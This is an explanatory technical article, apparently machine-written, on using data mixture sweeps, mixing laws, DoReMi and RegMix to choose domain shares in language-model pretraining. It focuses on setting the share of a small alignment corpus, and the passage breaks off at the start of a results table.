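# Using data mixture sweeps and mixing laws to set the share of alignment data in pretraining

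## Proportions, doses and small trial runs

A data mixture sweep is a set of training runs for a language model that differ in how much of the training text comes from each source. By comparing the finished models, developers estimate which proportions to use in a much larger run that they can usually afford only once. The technique was developed for ordinary kinds of data such as web pages, program code and mathematics. Some researchers now also add an alignment corpus, which is a collection of documents meant to make the model's behaviour safer or closer to stated values. A sweep is the obvious way to decide how much of it to include.

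### Training text and training stages

A language model predicts the next token in a text from the tokens before it. A token can be a short word, part of a longer word, a punctuation mark or a fragment of code. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. During it, the model processes trillions of tokens while an optimisation procedure adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to give the actual next token a higher probability.

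To check progress, developers keep some text out of training and compute the validation loss on it. For a held-out text of N tokens this is

L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(xₜ | all tokens before xₜ),

where p is the probability the model gives to the token xₜ that actually follows. If the model gives that token one chance in four, the loss on it is log 4, or about 1.39. Certainty would bring it to zero, so lower is better. Validation loss costs little to compute, exists for any text whatever, and moves even in very small models, which goes a long way to explain why mixture research relies on it.

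Midtraining follows pretraining, usually with higher-quality data and a falling learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters). Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant through example conversations, preference data and reinforcement learning. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the Allen Institute for AI's open model family of that name used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining, 100 billion for midtraining, and another 50 to 100 billion to extend the model to long documents. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the family's post-training data at 45 billion tokens.

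The border between pretraining and midtraining is partly a convention. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), midtraining means the cooldown at the end of pretraining. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which covers the generation before Olmo 3, it is a separate stage with its own data and 5 to 10% of the training computation. A figure such as "1% alignment data" is therefore ambiguous without the stage it refers to.

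### Mixtures, and what has to give way

A domain is one data source in a pretraining corpus, such as code or web text. Some researchers cut finer: Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, also count topics within a source as domains. The share of a domain is the fraction of training tokens that come from it, and the mixture is the full list of shares in a run. With m domains and shares h₁ to hₘ, a mixture must satisfy

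hᵢ ≥ 0 for every i, and h₁ + h₂ + … + hₘ = 1.

The set of all lists that meet these conditions is called the simplex. It is a line segment for two domains and a triangle for three. If the three domains are web, code and mathematics, each corner of the triangle is a mixture made entirely of one domain, and each point inside is a blend of all three. A mixture with 1% alignment data lies very close to the face of the simplex where the alignment share is zero.

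The shares sum to one, so raising one lowers at least one other. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (Mao and Du, 2026) connects this to an old branch of statistics that deals with recipes, where the total is fixed and an ingredient's effect can only be defined relative to what it replaces.

In Olmo 3's pretraining mixture, web pages supply 76.1% of the tokens, academic PDFs 13.6%, code 6.89% and mathematical web pages 2.56%, with small remainders from scientific papers and encyclopedias. If a developer added an alignment corpus at 1% and scaled every other domain down by the same factor, web pages would fall from 76.1% to 75.3% and mathematical pages from 2.56% to 2.53%, changes that are probably too small to notice. Taking the whole percentage point from mathematical pages would cut their share by 39%, to 1.56%. Both runs would contain 1% alignment data, but the second could easily produce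 a model that is worse at arithmetic because it trained on less mathematics, regardless of what the alignment documents contain.

A developer can also lengthen the run to make room for alignment data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added 5 billion tokens of synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems to 500 billion tokens of web text. Every other domain kept all its tokens, although its share fell slightly, and the run used about 1% more compute. An addition this small hardly changes the run, but an addition of 30% would change it substantially.

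### Proxy runs and target runs

The target run is the large run whose mixture a developer has to choose. The most direct way to choose would be to train the full model on each candidate mixture and keep the best. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulty as a nested optimisation problem. The outer problem is to pick the shares, but scoring each pick requires solving the inner problem of training a model.

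Running a mixture sweep at full model size is impractical. Ettinger and colleagues put the base training of their 32-billion-parameter model at about 47 days, mostly on 1,024 H100 GPUs, and the cost of the whole project through post-training at about $2.75 million, assuming $2 per GPU-hour. Training on twenty mixtures one after another on the same cluster would take more than two and a half years. Larger models need even more compute. One pretraining run of a 501-billion-parameter model took just under four weeks on 6,144 newer GPUs, according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

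Developers therefore make proxy runs, which are small training runs used to predict the outcome of the large one. For Olmo 3, the proxies were models of 30 million parameters, each trained on 3 billion tokens. Computation grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so one such run needs about a two-millionth of the computation of the 32-billion-parameter pretraining. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes a model for mathematics and search, used larger proxies, with 0.3 billion parameters and about 30 billion tokens.

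The usual procedure, described by Chen and colleagues in *Olmix*, is to train a batch of small proxy models on different mixtures, fit a function that predicts the result from the shares, and then search that function for the best mixture. The function is called a mixing law if it is an explicit formula for loss. The proxies' loss will be far worse than the target model's, but they can still stand in for full-size runs as long as the mixtures keep the same order from best to worst when the model grows, a property called rank preservation.

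Experiments on alignment data have so far had less room to cut costs. The models in *Alignment Pretraining* have 6.9 billion parameters, and each run takes about 20,000 H100-hours, or about $40,000 at the price above. A sweep of twenty runs would cost about $800,000.

### What counts as a dose

Deciding how much alignment data to use calls for a dose-response curve. The term comes from pharmacology and toxicology, where an experimenter gives different groups different amounts of a substance and plots the effect against the amount. The curve might stay flat up to a threshold, climb, and then level off, and its shape shows whether doubling the dose would have any further effect. In a sweep, the response is whatever outcome the developer measures after a run, such as a loss, a benchmark score, or the rate at which the model picks a misaligned action.

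In many training experiments, the dose is a number of inserted documents. A researcher adds one hundred documents to a corpus of millions, then a thousand, and the rest of the corpus stays practically the same. When the dose is a source's share of the mixture, each increase also reduces the share of other data, so the curve shows the combined effect of adding the source and removing what it replaced. Going from 1% to 2% may add new documents or only repeat the same ones, depending on the size of the source. A 1% share also contains far fewer documents in a short run than in a long one.

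"Dose" has three meanings. To write them out, let T be the token budget of the run, n the number of tokens in the alignment corpus, and h the corpus's share of the training mixture.

- The share is h.
- The token count is hT, the number of training tokens that come from the corpus.
- The number of passes is hT/n, or how many times training goes through the same documents. Many papers call passes epochs.

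Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, write passes in the same way. Take a corpus of 400 million tokens at a 1% share of a run of 1 trillion tokens. The token count is 0.01 × 1 trillion = 10 billion, and 10 billion divided by 400 million gives 25 passes. Now put the same corpus, at the same share, into a proxy run of 3 billion tokens:

| Run | Token budget T | Share h | Token count hT | Passes hT/n |
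|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target run, whole corpus | 1 trillion | 1% | 10 billion | 25 |
| Proxy run, whole corpus | 3 billion | 1% | 30 million | 0.075 |
| Proxy run, corpus cut to 1.2 million tokens | 3 billion | 1% | 30 million | 25 |

With the whole corpus, the proxy trains on only about one document in thirteen, once each. Cutting the corpus to 1.2 million tokens restores the 25 passes (this is repetition matching) but makes the text far less varied. No proxy setting can reproduce the target's 10 billion tokens, which exceed the entire proxy budget. A developer has to decide which kind of dose matters most for the effect in question, and for effects on behaviour the answer is not obvious.

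Large domains rarely need many passes over their data. In Beam's pretraining mixture, code has a 35.47% share, or 8.4 trillion tokens drawn from a pool of 3.6 trillion, which is 2.32 passes. Even the domain labelled "other", with a 0.65% share, supplies 155 billion tokens and uses only about three quarters of its pool. A 400-million-token corpus given that share would be repeated nearly 390 times. By contrast, Tice and colleagues generated about 11 billion tokens of synthetic documents for *Alignment Pretraining*, roughly half of them about aligned behaviour, so a 1% share there is roughly a single pass. Additional passes eventually stop helping and can do damage, which limits the share of any small corpus.

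### Why an alignment corpus is an awkward case

Researchers developed mixture methods around domains that make up a large part of the corpus. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) lists three open recipes in which web text makes up 77 to 93% of the tokens, code 6 to 12% and mathematics 1 to 3%. Beam gives code and English web text about 35% each. Developers mostly judge such domains by loss, either on held-out text or on the correct answers to test questions.

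An alignment corpus makes up about 1% or less of the pretraining data, and its purpose is to change a propensity, meaning how often a model chooses a certain kind of action when it could choose another, rather than to lower the loss. Tice and colleagues measure this by giving their models 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option, and counting how often the model chooses the misaligned one. A corpus could change that rate substantially while average loss on web text barely moved. Loss on the alignment documents would fall, but that loss measures only how well the model predicts such documents.

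An alignment corpus also needs a finer search. Zhou and colleagues vary their shares in steps of five percentage points, which is fine enough for the corpora they mix, but the alignment shares of interest probably all lie below 5%. It is therefore unclear whether a method built for shares in the tens of percent, and for a response that is smooth and takes little compute to measure, can set a share near 1% when the response is noisier and may not show up in a small model at all.

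### The decisions in a sweep, in order

*Olmix* lists seven questions for anyone setting up a mixing method: how large the proxies should be, how many to train, how to draw their mixtures, which kind of function to fit, whether to fit one per task or one for the average, how to account for limited data, and how to solve for the best mixture. These questions apply once the domains, the response and the target run have been chosen. Those are some of the harder choices with an alignment corpus, so the list needs to start with them.

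1. **Fix the target run and the stage.** One percent of Olmo 3's midtraining is 1 billion tokens, or 2.5 passes through a 400-million-token corpus. One percent of its pretraining is 59 billion, or nearly 150 passes. Ettinger and colleagues prefer to hold small, valuable sources back for midtraining.
2. **Draw the boundaries of the domains and count the tokens.** Stories about helpful AI systems and essays on ethics could form one domain or two. Each extra domain adds a dimension to the simplex and calls for more proxy runs. The count gives n, without which nobody can work out the passes.
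3. **Choose the response, and when to measure it.** A sweep for alignment data needs a measure of behaviour and at least one of capability. Measuring the base model is cheaper, but users meet the model after post-training.
4. **Set the range of shares, and say which domains give way.** The range should include zero, as the control.
5. **Choose the size and token budget of the proxies.** They must be large enough for the response to register. The developer also decides here whether to match shares alone or passes as well.
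6. **Choose the mixtures and the number of runs.** Some runs should repeat one mixture with a different random seed, since otherwise there is no telling an effect of the share from luck.
7. **Fit a function from shares to each response.** A formula that describes loss well has no special claim to describe a rate of misaligned choices.
8. **Set the limits and solve for the mixture.** The limits are a cap on passes and the amount of capability the developer is willing to give up.
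9. **Test the chosen mixture at an intermediate size.** It should run next to a rival or two, so that a change in their order comes to light before the target run starts.

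## Fitting a law that predicts loss from proportions

After training a batch of proxy models, a developer has measured losses for only a few of the thousands of mixtures worth considering. A mixing law is a formula that relates loss to the proportions of a mixture. The developer fits its few constants to the measured losses, then uses it to predict the loss for any other mixture.

This works better than one might expect because shares must lie between 0 and 1. A new mixture therefore usually lies between mixtures the developer has already tried, and the formula only has to interpolate. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data Mixing Laws* that many different formulas predict tolerably well for this reason. Most of the difficulty comes from predicting the loss of a larger model or a longer run, which requires extrapolation.

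### The exponential law

Ye and colleagues began with two domains from the Pile, a public training corpus: code from GitHub, and web text. They trained models of 70 and 160 million parameters on five mixtures, with code shares from 25% to 75%, and measured the loss on each domain separately. Once they had subtracted a constant from the losses, the logarithm of the remainder fell on a straight line when plotted against the share. A straight line in the logarithm means an exponential curve, and for m domains they extended it to

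Lᵢ(h) = cᵢ + kᵢ · exp(tᵢ₁h₁ + tᵢ₂h₂ + … + tᵢₘhₘ).

Lᵢ is the validation loss on domain i, and h₁ to hₘ are the shares (the paper writes r for them). The other letters are constants to estimate:

- cᵢ is the part of the loss that no change of mixture can remove.
- kᵢ scales the part that the mixture does affect.
- tᵢⱼ describes what training on domain j does to the loss on domain i. If it is negative, more of domain j lowers that loss; if it is positive, more of domain j raises it.

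That makes m + 2 constants for each validation domain. Seven domains, each with its own validation set, need 7 × 9 = 63 constants, which hold for only one model size and one token budget.

Because the shares sum to one, the data can determine only the differences between the t's. Adding 1 to every t and dividing k by e leaves the prediction for every mixture unchanged. If ten percentage points move from web text to code, the reducible part of the loss changes by a factor of exp(0.1 × (t_code − t_web)), whatever the shares of the other domains. Saying that code lowers the loss therefore always means that it lowers the loss more than the text it replaces, which is the same point Mao and Du make about recipes.

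Across five broad domains of the Pile, Ye and colleagues found that most cross-effects were close to zero, so the loss on a domain depended mainly on its own share. But dialogue data lowered the loss on internet text, and symbolic data (code and mathematics) raised the loss on prose.

They trained models on 32 blends of code, books and web text, fitted the formula's constants to 24 of them and predicted the losses for the other 8. The average error was 0.037 on code, 0.007 on books and 0.008 on web text. Always guessing the midpoint between the highest and lowest loss would have given errors of 0.88, 0.13 and 0.10. Of the four formulas they compared, two did well, and they kept the exponential one because it has fewer constants. They had ruled out a power law, the usual shape in scaling research, because it goes to infinity as the share goes to zero. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*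 (Shukor, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) also fitted the exponential form to 25 of its own mixtures and got errors of 0.21 to 0.44% on the remaining 59.

### A fit by hand

With only two domains, the whole exercise can be done by hand. Suppose a developer trains four small models on blends of web text and code. The losses below are invented and contain no noise.

| Code share | Web share | Loss on code (invented) | Loss on web text (invented) |
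|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 1.80 | 2.80 |
| 40% | 60% | 1.40 | 2.84 |
| 60% | 40% | 1.20 | 2.90 |
| 80% | 20% | 1.10 | 2.99 |

Let h be the code share, so the web share is 1 − h. The law for each loss then simplifies to c + k · exp(t·h), where c, k and t are constants. When the code shares are evenly spaced, each change in the loss is the previous change times a fixed factor.

The loss on code falls by 0.40, then 0.20, then 0.10. Each drop is half the previous one, so exp(0.2t) = 0.5 and t = ln 0.5 / 0.2 = −3.47. If the halving continued forever, the loss would fall by a further 0.05 + 0.025 + … = 0.10, so the floor c is 1.00. At a 20% share, the loss is 0.80 above that floor and exp(−3.47 × 0.2) is one half, so k = 0.80 / 0.5 = 1.60.

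The loss on web text climbs by 0.04, 0.06 and 0.09, a factor of 1.5 each time. The same steps give t = 2.03, c = 2.72 and k = 0.0533. The fitted laws are

L_code = 1.00 + 1.60 · exp(−3.47h) and L_web = 2.72 + 0.0533 · exp(2.03h).

For a fifth mixture, half code and half web text, the fitted curves predict losses of 1.283 and 2.867. A careful developer would train a model on that mixture and compare its losses with the predictions. The four points in this example lie exactly on the curves because they were constructed that way. Real losses scatter around the curves, so a computer searches for the constants that minimize the overall error.

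To find the best mixture, the developer first has to say what "best" refers to. Judged by code alone, the answer is 100% code; judged by web text alone, it is none. Take the plain average of the two losses. Its lowest point is where one more bit of code gains as much on the code loss as it costs on the web loss:

1.60 × 3.47 × exp(−3.47h) = 0.0533 × 2.03 × exp(2.03h).

This rearranges to exp(5.5h) = 51.3, so h = ln 51.3 / 5.5 = 0.72. At 72% code the average loss is 2.041.

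The curve is very flat near its minimum. The average loss is 2.050 with 60% code and 2.045 with 80%. Either share is close to optimal on this measure, but a prediction error of 0.01 could easily shift the recommended share by ten percentage points or more.

### Nested extrapolation

All of this describes small models, but Ye and colleagues also wanted to find the best mixture for a model of 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, without training any model at that scale on the candidate mixtures. In their runs, the ranking of 20 mixtures changed as models grew or trained for longer, so the best mixture for the small models might not be the best for the large one. They therefore extrapolated the losses to the larger scale first, then fitted the mixing law to the extrapolated losses.

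1. They chose 20 mixtures of RedPajama, a public corpus with seven domains, after a preliminary round of 40 mixtures on the smallest model. On each of the 20 they trained models of 70, 160, 305 and 410 million parameters for 30,000 steps, or 30 billion tokens. The learning rate followed the schedule of a 100,000-step run, as if training were going to continue.
2. For each of these runs they fitted a curve of loss against training steps S, of the form E₁ + B/S^β, and read off the loss at 100,000 steps.
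3. For each mixture that gave four extrapolated losses, one per model size. They fitted a second curve through them, E₂ + A/N^α with N the number of parameters, and read off the loss at 1 billion.
4. They now had 20 predicted losses at the target scale, fitted the mixing law to those, and searched it for the minimum.

Compared with the default, the winning mixture cut Common Crawl, the largest web source, from 67% to 12.5% and raised scientific papers from arXiv from 2.5% to 25%. The full-size model trained on this mixture reached the default model's final loss after 73% of the steps. By the end of training, it matched the loss expected from a default run 48% longer, though this figure is extrapolated from the default model's loss curve, not measured in an actual run.

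The saving has to be weighed against the computation the sweep uses. The paper calculates this, relative to one target run, by multiplying the number of mixtures by the proxy steps and the summed proxy sizes, then dividing by the product of the target's steps and size. With the numbers above, that is 20 × 0.3 × 0.945, or about 5.7 target runs' worth of computation to save roughly a quarter of one. This is fine for a demonstration. In serious use, Ye and colleagues expect the sweep to take only a fiftieth to a fifth of the target run's computation, assuming loss curves can be extrapolated across a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computation, as some large laboratories report.

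Each stage also passes its errors on to the next, a weakness Chen and colleagues point out in their survey. On three test mixtures, the step curves missed the final loss of 70-million-parameter models by 0.02 on average. The size curves missed by only 0.003, but that test extrapolated from 305 million parameters to 410 million, a much shorter jump than from 410 million to 1 billion. The predictions for the full-size models were too low. An error that affects all mixtures equally is harmless because it preserves their order, and the predictions did put the default and optimised mixtures in the right order. But if the errors differ between mixtures, even small ones could change the order when the minimum is as flat as the one in the example.

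The last step was also more complicated than the formula suggests, because Ye and colleagues judged the models on the Pile's validation set, which does not divide neatly into RedPajama's seven domains. They therefore treated it as a blend of 30 unnamed domains, each with its own exponential law and weight, which meant estimating about 300 constants from 20 mixtures. They argue that this works because most of the cross-effects are near zero, and they combined many separate fits to make the result more stable. The resulting law may well predict accurately, but it is closer to a small neural network, a comparison Ye and colleagues also make, and nobody can read the effect of a particular domain off its constants.

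### Laws with training length and model size built in

An alternative to stacking three curves is to put everything into one formula. Ge, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *BIMIX*, combine the share of a domain with the number of training steps s:

Lᵢ = (A / hᵢ^α) · (B / s^β + C),

with separate values of A, B, C, α and β for each domain. That is five constants per domain however many domains there are, although A only rescales B and C, so four would do. The price is that the loss on a domain depends on its own share and on no other. If web text gives way to mathematics, the predicted loss on code stays put, and it also stays put if web text gives way to more programming questions from Stack Exchange. Shukor and colleagues object to exactly this. On their own 200-million-parameter runs, BiMix missed unseen mixtures by 0.5 to 2.3%, while a law that includes every share missed by 0.15 to 0.26%.

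Ge and colleagues report a mean error below 0.2% for BiMix, but they measured it by predicting the last of up to 20 checkpoints in a run from the earlier checkpoints of the same run, on the same mixture. In a harder test, they fitted the law on four mixtures and predicted the loss on two others. The average R² on the Pile was 0.97, where 1 would be perfect, and the worst of its 22 domains scored 0.79. They computed R² along each training curve, so part of the score comes from predicting that loss falls during training, which any sensible formula would do.

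Even so, BiMix produced good mixtures. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the BiMix mixture matched the baseline's loss after 80,000 steps, while one trained on a mixture from the exponential law needed 160,000. The BiMix group ran this comparison, and their rivals ran the less flattering one. The two results are compatible, since a formula can predict losses somewhat inaccurately and still have its minimum at a good mixture.

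Shukor and colleagues add model size. With N parameters and a token budget of T, their additive law is

L = E + 1 / (C₁h₁^γ₁ + … + Cₘhₘ^γₘ) + A/N^α + B/T^β.

The last two terms are the familiar scaling law, in which loss falls towards a floor as the model and its training data grow. The mixture affects only the floor. The losses of two mixtures therefore differ by the same amount at every scale, and the best mixture for a small model is, by assumption, also the best for a large one.

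Their joint law drops this assumption. It replaces the fixed numbers A and B with quantities that depend on the shares. A becomes (C₁ᴬh₁ + … + Cₘᴬhₘ) raised to a power γᴬ, and B has the same form with its own constants. A mixture can therefore speed up early learning and still lead to a higher loss floor. Speed matters most for a small model trained on few tokens, but the terms with N and T shrink as the run grows, until the floor dominates. Chen and colleagues describe such a case, in which code and mathematics bring fast gains when the token budget is small and more varied web text matters more when it is large. The exponents α and β stay constant, but Shukor and colleagues also tried letting them vary with the shares and found no significant improvement.

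The joint law is more flexible than the additive law but has more constants to fit, 5 + 4m instead of 5 + 2m, where m is the number of domains. With eight domains the joint law has 37 constants, too many for the standard fitting routine, which starts from a grid of initial guesses and improves each one. Shukor and colleagues instead start from random guesses and let the search jump between nearby solutions. They minimise the Huber loss, which grows quadratically for small errors but only linearly for large ones, so that one unusual run cannot dominate the fit.

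They fitted both laws to language models of 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained on the seven domains of SlimPajama, a cleaned version of RedPajama. They then used the laws to predict the losses of 3-billion-parameter models on new mixtures. The additive law was more accurate on five of the seven domains, but its prediction for Wikipedia was off by 4.45%, and the joint law was slightly more accurate on average.

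| Law | Inputs | Constants per target loss | Can the best mixture depend on scale? | Errors its developers report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (Ye and colleagues) | All shares | m + 2 | Only by refitting for each model size and token budget | 0.007 to 0.037 in loss, new mixtures at the same scale |
| BiMix (Ge and colleagues) | Own share, steps | 5 | On training length, not on model size | Below 0.2% on average, last checkpoint of known runs |
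| Additive (Shukor and colleagues) | All shares, size, tokens | 5 + 2m | No | 0.31 to 4.45%, average 1.39%, at 3 billion parameters |
| Joint (Shukor and colleagues) | All shares, size, tokens | 5 + 4m | Yes, on both | 0.34 to 2.51%, average 1.30%, at 3 billion parameters |

On a loss of 2.5, an error of 1.3% is about 0.03, which is several times the gap in loss between 60% and 80% code in the worked example. A developer can use the laws to avoid bad mixtures, but they are probably not accurate enough to rank the best few.

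Shukor and colleagues found that about 10 mixtures were enough to fit their laws with three or four domains, and about 20 with six or eight. Their full set of language-model proxies took far more computation than this would require, at 2.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations, or about four times what it takes to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 150 billion tokens. In a second set of experiments, with text and images, the joint law predicted different best mixtures at different scales. The additive law's mixtures performed about as well, and a developer has to work out only one because it applies at every scale.

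### The target loss and who chooses it

Before fitting a mixing law, the developer has to choose a target loss, which is the loss on the text they want the model to predict well. It can be the loss on one domain, a weighted average over several, or the loss on a separate collection such as real questions from users. This choice can matter more than the choice of formula.

In the two-domain example, equal weights on code and web text led to 72% code. Suppose the developer instead cares about web text nine times as much as about code. The runs and fitted curves stay the same, but the condition for the minimum becomes exp(5.5h) = 51.3/9, and the best share of code drops to 32%, which is still more than three times its 10% weight in the target. Shukor and colleagues find that the best training mixture almost always differs from the mixture the developer wants to predict well, except when the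 target is a single domain.

They also show how much the choice of target loss matters at full size. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model on the mixture with the lowest predicted average loss over the seven training domains, and another on the mixture with the lowest predicted loss on OpenHermes, a small high-quality dataset used to turn base models into assistants. The first mixture was 12.1% Common Crawl and 17.0% Wikipedia. The second was 36.9% Common Crawl and 0% Wikipedia, which they raised to 1% by hand. The OpenHermes model scored 37 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, compared with 32 for the other model and 25 for a model trained on SlimPajama's standard proportions.

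A developer can also set a limit instead of a target. Ye and colleagues did this for continual pretraining, where an existing model trains further on a blend of its old data and new data. They took a 70-million-parameter model trained on the Pile, continued training it for 10 billion tokens on each of four blends of the Pile and Python code, and fitted the exponential law. Then they solved for the share of Python at which the loss on the Pile would end where it started. A run at that share confirmed the prediction, and the model improved at Python. In the worked example, a developer who will accept a web loss of at most 2.85 would solve 2.72 + 0.0533 · exp(2.03h) = 2.85 and get a ceiling of 44% code. This is probably the most natural use of a mixing law for alignment data, because the developer needs to know how much can be added before the model gets worse at something else.

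### An alignment corpus as one more domain

A developer can add an alignment corpus to any of these laws as domain m + 1. In the exponential law, this adds one new parameter t for each existing validation domain, such as web text or code, which describes how the alignment documents change the loss on that domain relative to the data they replace. It also adds a new loss to predict, on held-out alignment documents.

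The new t's can in principle measure how much the corpus worsens ordinary language modelling, but the effect of a small share may be too small to detect in the fit. In the invented example, moving one percentage point from web text to code raises the web loss by around 0.002 when code has a 20% share, well below the errors that Ye and colleagues report. BiMix could represent such an effect only through the drop in web text's share.

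The predicted loss on alignment documents is much less helpful. Shukor and colleagues find that when a single training domain is the target, the best mixture typically consists almost entirely of that domain. If the developer targets only the loss on alignment documents, the law would therefore recommend training on little else, which is close to absurd. If the developer gives that loss no weight, alignment documents get a share only to the extent that they help with other text. Between these extremes, the recommended share rises and falls with the weight, as it did for code, and proxy runs can't determine what the weight should be. The result then mostly reflects the developer's own opinion about how much alignment data to use.

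Even a sensible weight would apply to the wrong quantity, because loss measures how well the model predicts text, not how it behaves. If a corpus of stories about honest AI systems were replaced with one in which AI systems deceive their operators, the law would fit just as well, because loss on held-out stories of the same kind would still fall as their share rose. The two corpora could push the model's conduct in opposite directions and still produce nearly identical fitted curves. None of these laws uses a measurement like Tice and colleagues' scenarios. OpenHermes is the nearest thing to an alignment target in this work, and the resulting model was tested on knowledge, reasoning and language understanding, but not on conduct.

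The laws also assume that training never runs out of fresh text, which would be a problem even if loss were the right measure. Shukor and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation and call it unrealistic for very scarce, high-quality sources, which describes most alignment corpora. With the 400-million-token corpus at a 1% share, a developer would fit the law to proxy runs that repeat no text and then apply it to a target run that makes 25 passes over the corpus. Because the law has no term for repetition, it would count those passes as new text. It would most likely predict too low a loss and lead the developer to choose too high a share.

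Ye and colleagues avoid the problem by capping each domain's share at the number of tokens available in it divided by the token budget of the target run, so that no domain runs out. For the 400-million-token corpus, the cap is 0.04% of the trillion-token run, or 0.4% of a 100-billion-token midtraining stage. Both caps rule out mixtures that give the corpus a 1% share.

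## Searching for a mixture with DoReMi and RegMix

A developer can also search for a good mixture without writing down a mixing law. DoReMi adjusts the domain weights while a small model trains. RegMix trains hundreds of tiny models and fits a general-purpose regression to their losses. Both are a few years old, but developers of newer methods still use them as baselines.

### DoReMi and excess loss

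Some text is harder to predict than other text, so a high loss on a domain doesn't mean that the model needs more of it. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses excess loss, which is the loss of the model in training minus the loss of a finished reference model on the same text. Text that is close to random keeps a high loss in both models, and very easy text soon has a low loss in both, so the excess is small either way. It is large for text that the reference model has learned to predict and the model in training has not.

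The procedure has four steps.

1. Train a small reference model on a starting mixture, such as the default proportions of the corpus.
2. Train a proxy of the same size on batches that draw equally on all domains. Each domain's loss counts with a weight, which rises when the domain's excess loss is high.
3. Average each domain's weight over the whole proxy run. These averages are the shares.
4. Train the large model on that mixture in the ordinary way.

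For the update in step 2, let wᵢ be the weight of domain i and m the number of domains. Let λᵢ be the excess loss averaged over the domain's tokens in the batch, with negative values counted as zero. After each batch the new weight is

wᵢ ← (1 − c) · wᵢ exp(ηλᵢ) / Σⱼ wⱼ exp(ηλⱼ) + c/m.

DoReMi uses a step size η of 1 in all its experiments. The constant c, set to 0.001, blends in a little of the equal mixture so that no weight reaches zero.

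Suppose three domains start at one third each, with an excess loss of 0.3 on web text, 0.1 on code and zero on alignment documents. One update moves the weights to 39%, 32% and 29%. If the excess losses stayed the same for ten updates, the weights would reach 84%, 11% and 4%. In a real run they change, because putting more weight on web text soon lowers the loss on it. Training reduces the weighted loss while the updates shift weight towards the domain where the proxy's excess loss is largest. The procedure aims to make the largest excess loss as small as possible.

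Xie and colleagues ran DoReMi with 280-million-parameter models on the 22 domains of the Pile, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the resulting mixture. The share of Pile-CC, the Pile's sample of general web pages, rose from 11.2% to 60.6%, and the share of scientific papers from arXiv fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. The large model's average accuracy on five tests of question answering and text completion was 6.5 percentage points higher than that of a model trained on the Pile's default mixture. It matched that model's accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000, and its loss was lower on every domain, including those whose share had shrunk. The search used 8% as much computation as training the large model.

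The default mixture was easy to beat, though, because the Pile's creators had set it by rule of thumb. On another corpus, with eight domains, the first round of DoReMi did about as well as equal shares. A second round, which used the first round's mixture for the reference model, roughly matched shares that other developers had tuned on the test tasks.

The chosen mixture also depends on the size of the proxy. With a 1-billion-parameter proxy, most of the weight went to a different collection of web pages, and Pile-CC got less than 20%. Both mixtures improved the 8-billion-parameter model, whose average loss over the domains was 1.64 with the default mixture, 1.40 with the mixture from the 280-million-parameter proxy and 1.54 with the one from the 1-billion-parameter proxy. Since two such different mixtures both beat the default, the default was probably poor, and it's hard to call either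 of them the best. The larger proxy also had a higher loss than an ordinary 1-billion-parameter model on all 22 domains. Xie and colleagues suspect that their optimiser works less well at that size.

### RegMix and its 512 tiny models

*RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single long proxy run with many short ones that can run in parallel. It assumes rank preservation, so the proxies can be very small. Each has two layers and 1 million parameters, not counting the vocabulary tables, and trains on 1 billion tokens.

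Liu and colleagues used the 17 domains of the Pile that were free of copyright problems. They drew 512 mixtures from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random shares that sum to one. The distribution has one parameter per domain; the ratios between the parameters set each domain's average share, and their total determines how far individual draws stray from those averages. Liu and colleagues set the averages to the domains' proportions in the corpus and varied the total from 0.1 to 5. When the total is low, nearly all of a mixture tends to come from a single domain.

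RegMix then fits two kinds of regression to predict a proxy's loss from its shares. The linear regression multiplies each share by a coefficient and adds the results, with a penalty on large coefficients during fitting. The other, LightGBM, builds a long series of small decision trees. Each tree sorts mixtures by thresholds such as "more than 30% web text", and each new tree corrects the remaining errors. LightGBM can represent curved relationships and interactions that the linear model misses, but it doesn't produce a readable formula.

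The search is crude. The regression predicts the loss for many random mixtures, and the average of the 100 with the lowest predicted loss becomes the training mixture. Predicting the loss for a million mixtures takes less than 10 seconds on an ordinary processor.

Liu and colleagues minimised the loss on Pile-CC alone. They had trained 64 models of 1 billion parameters on different mixtures and were surprised to find that loss on Pile-CC tracked most test scores better than loss on Wikipedia did. They used the same models to check rank preservation. LightGBM's ranking of the mixtures, predicted from the tiny proxies, had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the actual ranking at 1 billion parameters and 25 billion tokens (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.88 for the linear model.

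A correlation of 0.97 is impressive for models a thousandth of the size, and higher than the results of Ye and colleagues would suggest, since their mixtures changed order as models grew. But the 64 mixtures ranged from 0.6% to 62% Pile-CC, and mixtures that different are easy to rank. The ranking could still be wrong among the best few, which are the ones a developer has to choose between.

For a fixed amount of computation, training more proxy models improved predictions more than training each one longer. Prediction accuracy stopped improving after about 250 million tokens per proxy, and 512 models trained on 200 million tokens each gave better predictions than 128 models trained on 800 million each.

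The winning mixture was 87% Pile-CC and 6.4% chat logs from Ubuntu support channels, with small shares of ten other domains and practically none of the remaining five. On the 13 tests common to both experiments, the model trained on it averaged 49.0, against 47.9 for the best of the 64 random mixtures. A model trained on nothing but Pile-CC scored 48.4 on the same tests, without any search. Liu and colleagues include this simple alternative in their main comparison:

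| Mixture | Share of Pile-CC | Estimated search cost (operations) | Average on 14 tests | Average on 9 tests, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile default | 14% | 0 | 45.1 | 39.5 ± 0.3 |
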